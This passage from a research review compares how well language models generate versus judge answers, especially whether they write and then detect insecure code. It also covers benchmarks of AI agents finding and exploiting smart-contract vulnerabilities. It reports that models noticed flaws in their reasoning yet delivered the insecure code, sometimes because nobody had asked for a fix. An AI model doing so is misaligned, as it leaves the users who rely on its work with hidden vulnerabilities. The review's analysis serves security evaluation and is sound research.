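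*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design on ordinary models, including Llama and GPT models, and found almost no benefit. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the best. On average, picking changed accuracy by −0.8 points on school mathematics, −1.0 on trivia and +0.1 on a test of truthfulness. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37% to 20% on trivia, much worse than if it had picked at random. Training may explain the difference from Saunders and colleagues, who trained their models on examples of the judging task, whereas Jiang and colleagues only gave theirs a prompt with a few examples.

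Jiang and colleagues started from the assumption that judging is no better than generating, and rejected it in only 2 of 56 tests. This is weak support for the assumption, because a test can fail to reject something false. Choosing among a model's answers to a question also can't help when they are all right or all wrong. GPT-4-turbo was already right on 93.6% of the mathematics problems, so even a perfect judge could have improved its score only slightly.

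Two older models in the study did gain from picking, by 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthfulness. They were trained to fill in missing stretches of text instead of continuing it. This fits the idea that ordinary next-token training favours generation, although their training data also differed.

### Models that check while they solve

Newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, make generating and judging harder to separate. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much the share of right answers rises when a judge filters out the answers it considers wrong. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Models with reasoning training had gains close to zero when they judged their own answers.

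One cause was that models that were better at solving problems more readily accepted their own wrong answers. Reasoning training made this worse, although it made the same models better at judging answers from other model families. Judges were also more lenient towards answers that resembled what they would have written.

Lu and colleagues suspected that reasoning models had already done the checking. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models. In the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the figure was 1–2%. If the first check works, the errors that remain are ones the model tends to miss, and asking it again finds little. A gain near zero therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model judges badly, because some of its judging now happens while it generates. (The phrases alone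 don't show that the checks work, however.)

Other recent tests still find that judging is easier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very hard mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Except on a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly. Approving every step would only match the share written correctly, so a higher score suggests some ability to spot errors. The result means less for solutions that are mostly wrong, because a judge could also get a higher score by rejecting every step. If only 30% of the steps were right, rejecting them all would score 70%.

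Davidson and colleagues found that a leading model was better at judging facts it had only half learned than at producing them. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. The average of the last two is 84%, which is what a judge would get by knowing 68% of the scores and guessing the rest. Guessing therefore explains part of the gap between 84% and 50%, but not all of it. For well-documented facts, such as recent stock-market prices, the model did well at both tasks and the gap nearly closed. More reasoning made little difference to either ability.

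### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A code reviewer usually has to explain what is wrong as well as notice that something is. Saunders and colleagues measured the ability to explain flaws separately, using summaries written to answer a particular question about a text. The model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how serious the criticism was, and the answer with the less serious flaw counted as the better one. The researchers then compared these choices with the ones the model made when it gave only a verdict.

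On summaries and on a logic puzzle, selecting answers by the models' verdicts gave better results than selecting them by the models' critiques. On summaries, this gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models probably detected problems they didn't put into words. But they point out that a verdict can rest on a shortcut. A model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor without finding any flaw in the summary it is judging. A model judging code could similarly learn to treat untidy code as suspect, and so reach some correct verdicts without being able to give a useful explanation.

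On addition and a reading-comprehension test, the critiques did better than the verdicts. On these tests and the logic puzzle, however, a program replaced the human raters and checked whether each critique was valid. A model could therefore suggest uncertain flaws, and the program would reject the wrong ones. A human reviewer could filter a model's suggestions in the same way. In a separate experiment, people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone.

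### Training one ability and watching the other

To raise agreement, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca only on the cases where its answer and verdict matched, without telling it which answers were right. After three rounds, its average agreement rose from 65% to 94%. Its average accuracy over the six tasks rose from 64% to 74% at answering and from 80% to 88% at judging. This worked because answers that passed the model's own check were more often correct.

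More agreement did not always mean more accuracy, though. On the number-changing task, agreement rose from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the share of right answers fell from 63% to 48%.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained some small models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions, then tested how accurately they judged another model's solutions. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training on solving left judging accuracy at 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on solving lowered judging accuracy from 60% to 55%. The paper concludes that better solving does not bring better judging, but for its largest model, with 7 billion parameters, training on solving raised judging accuracy by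 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training on judging.

Experiments on forgetting are more relevant to removing an ability. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off well above the level for producing them. Larger models retained more. This suggests that recognition can survive damage that destroys generation, as a developer would want when removing a model's ability to write exploits. But these were single facts, such as the name of a cure, and recognizing an attack may take the same multi-step reasoning as writing one. The researchers also did not try to recover the lost answers, so the models may still have stored them and only had difficulty retrieving them.

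### Is the gap an artifact of the test?

A model may fail at judging because of how it was asked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message, a model explained that the answer is 2. When the mistake was in its own reply, it simply stopped. Tsui defines the blind spot as

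1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of users' mistakes and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89%, so these models had the knowledge they needed to correct their own mistakes.

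However, those were mostly planted mistakes. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4–11%. Wording therefore explains some failures to judge, but probably few of those that matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues also gave their judges two or three times as many worked examples and, in some tests, examples with reasoning, but the benefit of picking stayed small or negative.

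Another objection is that a model may rank answers well but label too many of them correct. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Such a model would look like a better judge if its accuracy were measured only on correct answers. Saunders and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the judge only ranks two answers to the same question, which requires no threshold for calling either one good.

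Unequal difficulty is the most damaging objection, because it can reverse the result. Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a person might have a place among its options. Judging then beat generating by a wide margin, even though the models and questions were the same. A claim that a model judges better or worse than it generates therefore means little without a description of the wrong answers it had to reject.

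Researchers can't fix this by using only errors that models actually make, because those vary too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found, as Song and colleagues did, that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. It also found that judges recognize correct answers more often on easier problems, but that their success at catching errors does not vary consistently with difficulty. A judge that looks reliable on a weak model's answers may miss many more errors in a strong model's answers.

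### Using these designs for code and attacks

The design with shared answers also suits ordinary code. A model could write ten versions of a function and pick the safest, and the same security test could then compare its pick with the average for all ten. A hard test of judging should pair each vulnerable function with its patched version, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do. An unrelated safe function would be like the misplaced trivia answers. The results of Lu and colleagues also give a reason to try a reviewer from a different model family, although their experiments included no security tasks.

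Ranking answers doesn't tell a defender how many false alarms to expect. A judge could rank every vulnerable function above its patched version and still lack a threshold for separating safe functions from unsafe ones. Setting that threshold requires testing the judge on large amounts of harmless material, in roughly the proportions found in actual use. In most of these experiments, by contrast, wrong answers were common, often making up half the test.

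These experiments also had no attackers. The wrong answers were a model's unintended errors or a researcher's substitutions, and nobody revised them until they fooled the judge, as the sender of a phishing email can. Swapping two details was enough to fool GPT-4 when it judged summaries, so scores on accidental errors probably overstate how well a model would detect deliberate ones.

Generation is also harder to measure in security, because models may refuse. Li and colleagues left the GPT models' scores out of the harmful-questions task because those models gave the same stock reply to every question. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so a test that counts refusals as failures can wrongly make the model look better at judging than at generating.

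## Experiments on writing and reviewing code with the same model

Programmers often ask the model that wrote a program to review it too. Several studies have measured how well models do both. Blain and Noiseux draw the strongest conclusion, that models can recognize common flaws but don't apply this knowledge when they write code, though their data support only part of this claim.

### The Broken by Default experiment

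Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 programming requests, 100 in each of five areas. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the strongest available at the time. The analysis tool COBALT flagged 55.8% of the resulting 3,500 programs as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It varied more between areas, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

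COBALT looks for suspicious patterns, such as the unguarded allocation. In some cases it also writes the condition for the flaw as a formula and uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for an input that satisfies it. Z3 found one for 1,055 programs. For the allocation, it returns values such as n = 2^30 + 1. This proves that the multiplication can wrap if sizes are 32 bits and n can take any 32-bit value. It does not prove that an outsider can choose n, or that anyone will run the program on a machine with 32-bit sizes, so the paper's phrase "proven exploitable" is too strong.

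Blain and Noiseux also built test programs around seven of the findings, and six failed as predicted. Four had memory errors, one exposed a password, and one let an injected database query read every record. But seven selected cases aren't enough to estimate how many of the 1,055 findings are dangerous.

Both researchers are founders of a security company, Cobalt AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding many flaws that other tools miss. They conclude that formal verification, the kind of proof COBALT attempts, should be mandatory when developers review AI-written code for critical systems. CodeQL, an established code analyzer, found none of 90 proven flaws in a smaller set of programs, partly because the two tools use different criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. CodeQL's overflow checks look for a path from untrusted input to the dangerous operation, or for a known unsafe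 pattern, while COBALT doesn't require such a path.

The smaller set came from sending 50 requests to each of five models. COBALT flagged 64.8% of these 250 programs. Blain and Noiseux then repeated the requests with instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, and the rate fell to 60.8%, or ten fewer programs. Mistral Large had six fewer flagged programs, Llama 3.3 had one more, and the rate for code that allocates memory hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned from C code on the internet, most of which doesn't guard against integer overflow.

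Finally, they showed each model its own proven flaws from the smaller set and asked it to review the code for vulnerabilities. The models recognized 70 of the 89 flaws (78.7%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o caught 12 of 18.

### What the 78.7% leaves out

The paper contrasts the 78.7% with the 55.8%, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 55.8% comes from 500 requests to seven models, and the 78.7% comes from 50 requests to five models, one of which, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is not among the seven.

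A more serious problem is that every program in the review was vulnerable, so a reviewer that always answers "vulnerable" would have caught all 89. COBALT had flagged nothing in 88 of the 250 programs, and having the models review those too would have shown how often they raise false alarms. A harder test would add the missing guard to each flawed program and ask the models about both versions.

The choice of programs also favours judging. The review included only programs that the models had got wrong, so their writing score on this set was zero and any recall looks like an advantage for judging. A test that instead collected flaws a model had missed on review, and measured how often it wrote the same functions safely, would favour generating in the same way.

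On the other hand, some of the 19 misses may have been correct verdicts, since the unguarded allocation is harmless on some machines.

The experiment shows that models often flag flawed code they have just written. A programmer who asks for a review will therefore learn of many flaws, but the model may also flag many harmless lines.

### How many alarms are real

Let p be the share of functions that are vulnerable, R the reviewer's recall and F its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

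p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 functions are vulnerable and the reviewer's recall is 78.7%. Blain and Noiseux did not measure false positives, so we assume a rate of 20%. The reviewer catches about 79 of the 100 vulnerable functions and flags 1,980 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 79 of its 2,059 alarms, or about 4%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8%.

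An assumed rate of 20% is not pessimistic. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable. They counted a vulnerability as caught only if the model also named the right type of flaw. The last column applies the formula to their results.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alarms if 1% of functions are vulnerable |
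|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 1.9% |

The test included only 72 safe functions, so these rates are rough. Codex's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be between 9% and 25%. Dahiya and colleagues also promote their own security models, one of which had a false-positive rate of 9.7% on this test. Even at that rate, only about 8% of alarms would be real.

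Requiring a second reviewer to agree would still leave mostly false alarms. Suppose the second reviewer has the same recall of 78.7% and false-positive rate of 20%, and makes its errors independently. Keeping only the alarms that both raise leaves about 62 real ones and 396 false ones, so 14% are real. But Dahiya and colleagues found functions that every model falsely flagged, so the errors are not independent.

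How often a reviewer's alarms are real depends as much on the share of vulnerable code as on the reviewer. In Blain and Noiseux's smaller set, where 36% of programs had proven flaws, 69% of the same reviewer's alarms would be real. Checking new code written for risky tasks is therefore much easier than scanning a mature code base in which flaws are rare.

This advantage shrinks as models write safer code. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) ran security tests on working programs. Between 24% and 60% of the programs from open models failed, but only 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol and 6% of those from Claude Opus 5 did. If 6% of programs are insecure, only about 20% of our reviewer's alarms are correct.

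De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found a similar trend across 32 models from seven families. In every family, the newest models write more code that both works and passes security tests than the first models did, but they still write some working code that is insecure. The newest models from Google and OpenAI are worse than earlier ones at avoiding some memory and integer flaws of the kind in our allocation example.

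### Perfect recall in CoV-Eval

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) used their CoV-Eval test to measure how well 20 models complete code, repair vulnerable programs, detect vulnerable programs and identify the type of flaw. Much like Blain and Noiseux, they conclude that most models identify vulnerable code well but still write it. GPT-4o, for example, caught 99.6% of the vulnerable programs, but only 73% of the code it wrote was secure.

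The detection test contained 531 programs, and the published scores fit a mix of 477 vulnerable programs and 54 safe ones. With that mix, a reviewer that flagged every program would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 2 · 477 / (531 + 477) = 94.64%. Two small models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, got exactly these scores. GPT-4o's scores imply that it flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs and 52 of the 54 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 96%. Mistral-7B flagged only 40% of the vulnerable programs, but it also flagged only 26% of the safe ones (14 of 54), so it may have been better than GPT-4o at telling the two kinds apart.

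A model can't name the type of flaw correctly just by flagging everything. GPT-4o named the right type 43% of the time. ChatGLM3-6B, despite its perfect recall, did so less than 4% of the time, which is no better than guessing among the 18 types. The models also often failed to repair a program when told which flaw it had. Claude 3 Sonnet repaired the most programs, 66%, while ChatGLM3-6B repaired 24%.

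CoV-Eval's scores for writing don't reflect whether the code worked. A small model trained on human labels judged only whether it was secure, and as de Moura and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing has no security weaknesses. ChatGLM3-6B scored 74%, slightly above GPT-4o.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Testing models on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions removes the reward for flagging everything. PrimeVul, a dataset built from flaws in real software, introduced this test. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same 1,000 pairs, drawn from PrimeVul and other sources:

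| Model | Flagged both | Flagged only the vulnerable one | Flagged only the patched one | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 12.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points |
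| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6 points |

The share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it gets backwards is a fairer score than the share right alone. A program that flags each function at random with probability q gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right and the same share backwards, so it scores zero. With q = 0.5, it gets 25% of the pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. For 37 of the 68 models, they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

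The models were not answering at random, though. For 64 of the 68, the verdicts on the two functions matched more often than independent verdicts would. The verdicts seem to depend mostly on what the two functions share, which might be a general resemblance to dangerous code, and hardly at all on the patch.

These scores have not clearly improved with time. On PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4 got 13% right in 2024, while the seven newer models got between 7% and 18%. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that four models without special training got fewer than 6% of pairs right. By contrast, *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk put the best other result for models without special training at about 22%, so somebody should repeat the GPT-4.1 test before anyone relies on it.

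Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a system of several cooperating agents that got 64% right. The system first works out what the code is supposed to do, which supplies some of the context that a lone function lacks. Datasets of this kind contain many wrong labels. Cichoń and Dmitruk also had no human scores for comparison.

GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the vulnerable functions but also flagged most of the patched ones. A model could therefore reach the 78.7% recall in Blain and Noiseux's review with very little ability to tell safe code from unsafe code. Their models may have been better at telling them apart, because a short, complete program is probably easier to judge than a function taken from a large project, but we can't tell without a false-positive rate.

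### Noticing a flaw and delivering it anyway

A model may identify a real flaw during review and still not fix it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models that show their full reasoning before they answer. The 173 tasks came from CWEval and SecCodeBench, two benchmarks that test whether a program works and then attack it. Of the programs that worked, 13% to 36% failed a security test on CWEval, and 43% to 61% failed one on SecCodeBench.

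The models usually drafted the code while reasoning and could then reread it. For five of the six models, more than 73% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in a draft. After finishing the draft, the models wrote an average of between 203 and 6,028 more tokens of reasoning before delivering the code.

One task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Qwen3.6 noted early on that the characters # and ? would make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. It reread the draft, judged the checks sufficient and delivered the code unchanged. An attacker could enter "evil.com#" and send the request to evil.com, because everything after # is no longer part of the domain.

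Han and colleagues then told two of the models to reread their drafts and fix any weaknesses. They used only tasks on which a model had produced working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. The share of runs that produced secure, working code was under 15% without the instruction and between 55% and 66% with it. This is a much bigger effect than the four points Blain and Noiseux found, but the two teams used different models, tasks and ways of finding flaws, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to the instruction to reread.

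Han and colleagues read all 187 runs that still delivered insecure code despite the instruction. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning. Sometimes it declined to fix the problem because nobody had asked for a fix, or because it assumed another part of the system would handle it. In other cases its fix was incomplete. For example, it blocked private network addresses but still followed redirects to them. A yes-or-no detection test would count all of these cases as successes.

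SecReason scans a model's draft as the model writes it. When a rule matches, the system interrupts with a warning that names the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a fix. With these warnings, between 73% and 98% of runs produced secure, working code. But Han and colleagues had derived the rules from the same two models' earlier answers to the same tasks. When they derived rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs on that half and only 7% on the other half. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how models respond to accurate warnings than of whether anyone can supply such warnings for new code.

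Much of the improvement also came from the suggested fix. When Han and colleagues left it out but still named the flaw and quoted the code, the share of secure, working programs fell from 80% to 60% for Qwen3.6 and from 88% to 62% for Gemma 4. The general instruction to reread had given similar results, 62% for Qwen3.6 and 59% for Gemma 4.

A model that repairs code after a warning may be following the warning without having recognized the flaw. To test this, Han and colleagues made some rules flag safe code. When a false warning interrupted the reasoning, the models rejected it outright in 45% of the runs examined. When it came after the finished answer, as a new instruction, they accepted it 75% of the time and often tried to "fix" the safe code.

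Models sometimes fix their own flaws by rereading their code. Among programs that turned out secure, Han and colleagues found 45 real flaws in early drafts that the models had repaired without help. The flaws in the delivered code are the ones that remained after this rereading, so asking the same model for another review may add little, as Lu and colleagues found with reasoning models in mathematics.

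Warnings that a model writes for itself before coding help less. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had models list possible vulnerabilities in a task and then write the code. This reduced insecure code by only 1.9% on average, although GPT-4o improved by 12.4%. The warnings worked better when they identified the relevant weakness, how it could arise in the task and how to avoid it.

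### Choosing the safer of several programs

A reviewer can also help by choosing among several versions of a program. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 63,684 programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks. An auditing model received each program twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once with an instruction to review its style. In both cases it was supposed to output the code, with changes where needed. Instead of letting it write, the researchers calculated the probability it gave to each token of the original program. For token t, they define

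d_t = log p_style(t) − log p_security(t)

A high d_t means the model would readily copy the token in a style review but not in a security review. One program passed a user's input to `eval`, a command that runs text as code. The program's next token had a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, so d_t was more than ln 51, or about 3.9. A missing check can also raise d_t, because in the security review the model assigns a low probability to the token that appears where the check should be.

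Rahman and colleagues combined these values into a score for each program and picked the version with the lowest score. Where the choice mattered, this method chose secure code 74% of the time, compared with 54% for random choice. They also compared the method with a leading model that gave its judgment in words. On the sample used for this comparison, the method chose secure code 77% of the time and the leading model 68%, although the leading model was better at pointing to the flawed line. This is further evidence that a model's written verdict may not reflect all the relevant information the model has.

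However, even a perfect judge couldn't have found a secure alternative for 86% of the insecure programs, because every other working version that the same model wrote for the task was insecure too.

Rahman and colleagues argue that models have security knowledge they don't use when writing code. Their method doesn't settle this, because the model that audits the code can be different from the one that wrote it.

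### Looking inside the model

Probes can test more directly whether a model holds information about vulnerabilities that it doesn't express. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) compared probes with ordinary questions on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming. They described a type of flaw to the model, gave it four examples and asked whether a piece of code had that flaw. Half of the code was vulnerable, so guessing would get 50% right. The probes read the model's activations on the same kind of code.

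| Model size | Answer to the question | Probe, code only | Probe, with examples in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| 7 billion parameters | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14 billion parameters | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The comparison is uneven. The largest model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time, and a little over half of its usable answers were right. Each probe also learned from about 50 to 150 labelled programs with one type of flaw, while the question included only four examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of training a classifier. Even so, the activations clearly differ between vulnerable and secure code, because a probe could not succeed otherwise.

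Similar signals appear while a model writes. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the activations behind each new token with an internal direction associated with code security, and concluded that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. "Aware" is an interpretation, and an explanation that assumes less is that risky code produces distinctive activations.

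In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to programming requests, some as small as a single character. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a model leave out a check on where a program unpacks files, so a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder.

Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token of the request to predict whether the code the model was about to write would both work and be secure. The probes had an average AUC of about 0.70. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.753 when safe code needed an extra step to handle input and 0.674 when it needed a single safe choice, such as a strong algorithm. The researchers suggest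 that a model settles the structure of its code early but makes single choices only when it reaches them. They sorted the flaws into these two groups by hand, so the explanation needs an independent test.

These probes predict what a model is about to do, which doesn't show that the model can recognize it as unsafe. Each probe was also trained on many variants of the same request, for one model and one language, so it might have learned that a certain typo leads to shorter code rather than anything about security. And because the probes predicted whether code would be both working and secure, some of their success may come from predicting whether it would work.

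### Decodable information and knowledge in use

A probe shows that somebody can extract information from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to write or judge code. Suppose the activations are a list of numbers h, and the model bases its verdict on the weighted sum w·h. A probe finds different weights v such that v·h predicts which programs are vulnerable. If v and w are at right angles, then for any number c

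w·(h + c·v) = w·h

Changing the activations along the probe's direction therefore has no effect on the verdict. The probe could be right every time even if the model's verdicts are no better than guesses. Real models are more complicated, but the same thing can happen in them.

The probe may also learn part of the task itself. Activations carry a great deal of information about the input, including its length, and a classifier trained on labels can use any of it to make predictions. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the patched function was the longer one in 87.5% of pairs. A rule that labels the shorter function in each pair as vulnerable would beat their probes using length alone.

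Length did not fully explain the probes' accuracy, since on pairs of similar length they still clearly beat a simple word-frequency classifier, which got 64% right. But their median accuracy fell to 55% on pairs where the patch had removed code, so they had apparently learned to detect the kind of code that patches add. This could help a probe detect an added guard, but detecting a guard does not establish whether the program needs one.

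If models based their verdicts on this signal, those with more accurate probes should also be better judges. Cichoń and Dmitruk found little sign of this. Across 67 model versions, probe accuracy stayed between 76% and 83%, although the models' verdicts differed widely.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not run this test, but Yu and colleagues ran it for writing code. When they pushed activations along the probe's direction towards "secure", the share of secure code from the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 76.8% to 84.3%, while the share from the other two models fell slightly. Pushing towards "vulnerable" also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share, to 80.4%, when it should have lowered it.

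Yu and colleagues got more consistent results when they used the difference between the average activations for secure and vulnerable code. All three models then changed as expected in both directions, although four of the six changes were only about a point. They measured security with CodeQL, which had missed all 90 of Blain and Noiseux's proven flaws, so they may have missed some effects.

The information can therefore influence what a model writes, at least in some cases, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it when nobody interferes.

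A defender may not need the model itself to use the information, because a separate probe can flag suspicious code even if the model's own verdict is a guess. Developers already use probes to catch misuse. The difference between having the information and using it matters more when a developer tries to remove a model's ability to write exploits but keep its ability to recognize flaws. Afterwards, the model might give worse verdicts although a probe could still recover the information, or it might keep the information but lose the ability to explain or fix a flaw. A test of removal should therefore measure verdicts, probe results and repairs separately.

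## Benchmarks that score finding and exploiting separately

Several benchmarks separately measure how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. They test agents, which are models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, often for hours. On EVMbench, which uses smart contracts, the best exploitation score is far above the best detection score. On CyberBinGym, which uses compiled programs, agents instead find most of the flaws but exploit few of them.

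Much of this disagreement comes from how each benchmark defines its tasks. In some, an agent has to exploit a flaw to get credit for finding it, and in others it has to find the flaw before it can exploit it. (*ExploitGym* (2026), which scores exploitation alone, and *ExploitBench* (2026), which divides it into 16 measured steps, start from a known flaw and so don't allow this comparison.)

### EVMbench

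OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It uses flaws from 40 past audits of smart contracts, mostly competitions in which independent auditors win prizes for finding flaws in a project's code. In the Detect task, an agent reads the code and writes an audit report. A language model then compares the report with the flaws that human auditors found, and the score is the share of those flaws that the report covers. In the Exploit task, the agent has to take the contracts' funds on a private test blockchain. A program then checks the balances and gives partial credit if the agent took only some of the funds.

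The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led at detection on EVMbench with 45.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex led at exploitation with 72% (72.2% in the original paper). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now counts 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120 and gives the best exploitation score as 71.0%.

The two scores cover different sets of flaws, since Detect used all 120 and Exploit used a selected 24. Agents in Exploit also had to find the flaws themselves, so with the same flaws and effort, they could hardly have exploited more than they found. The higher exploitation score must therefore come from the choice of flaws or from a more thorough search. OpenAI reports that agents in Detect sometimes stopped after reporting one issue, while those in Exploit had an explicit goal and could keep trying until the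 funds were gone, which is a reason to suspect that the search made a difference.

Detect is also a poor measure of judging in the full sense, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. When an agent reports something that the auditors didn't list, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether the agent raised a false alarm or the auditors missed a real flaw.

The list of flaws has errors too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked some of the newest entries and concluded that at least four "high severity" flaws are not exploitable. An agent that correctly left those four out would lose 3.3 points. The score also depends on the software around the model. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that the company's own specialized tool found 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus.

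### What the hints changed

EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". In a test of this, GPT-5.2's score on the Exploit task rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when it received hints beforehand.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) quotes these figures and a second version with an intermediate hint level. In the second version, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% with a hint about the faulty mechanism, and 95.8% with a further hint related to the grading. The second version probably includes one more flaw, since the first fits a rise from 15 to 22 out of 23 and the second a rise from 15 to 23 out of 24.

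The intermediate step weakens the conclusion. An agent that has found a flaw knows the faulty mechanism, but not necessarily what result the grader checks for. The hint about the mechanism added 14 points and the hint about grading added 19, so more than half of the improvement may have come from help with something other than discovery.

### New attacks on real contracts

Peng and colleagues repeated the EVMbench tests with more models and agent software. Their best detection score was 47.5%, close to the original 45.6%, but the exploitation scores changed a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 72.2%, now scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best exploitation score, 61.1%. Of the 15 setups tested on both tasks, 11 scored higher at exploitation and the other four at detection. They ran most setups only once, so small differences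 mean little.

They then collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. Every model in the test was already public by then, so none could have learned about the attacks in training. Each contract had one flaw to find. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 (65%) of the 20 flaws for which grading worked. Five agents tried to exploit each of the 22 contracts, with up to six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts succeeded.

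Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck. It does show that finding a flaw is not enough, since the model identified 13 flaws and exploited none. But it matters why exploitation fell from 61% to zero.

Models may have memorized the audit reports behind EVMbench. About 36 of its 40 projects date from before August 2025, and OpenZeppelin notes that the training data of leading models ran to between May and August of that year. Memorization should have helped detection as well, though, and Opus 4.6 detected a larger share of the new flaws than of the old ones. (The comparison is loose, because an EVMbench project has three flaws on average.)

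Another experiment suggests that memorization helps detection more than exploitation. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared scores on attacks from before 2025 with scores on later ones. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. They suggest that public write-ups reveal a flaw's location and type, which is all their detection test requires. However, they treat every attack since the start of 2025 as later than the models' training data. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested several Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7, and listed the latest training cutoff among them as January 2026. Some of the later attacks may therefore have been in the training data.

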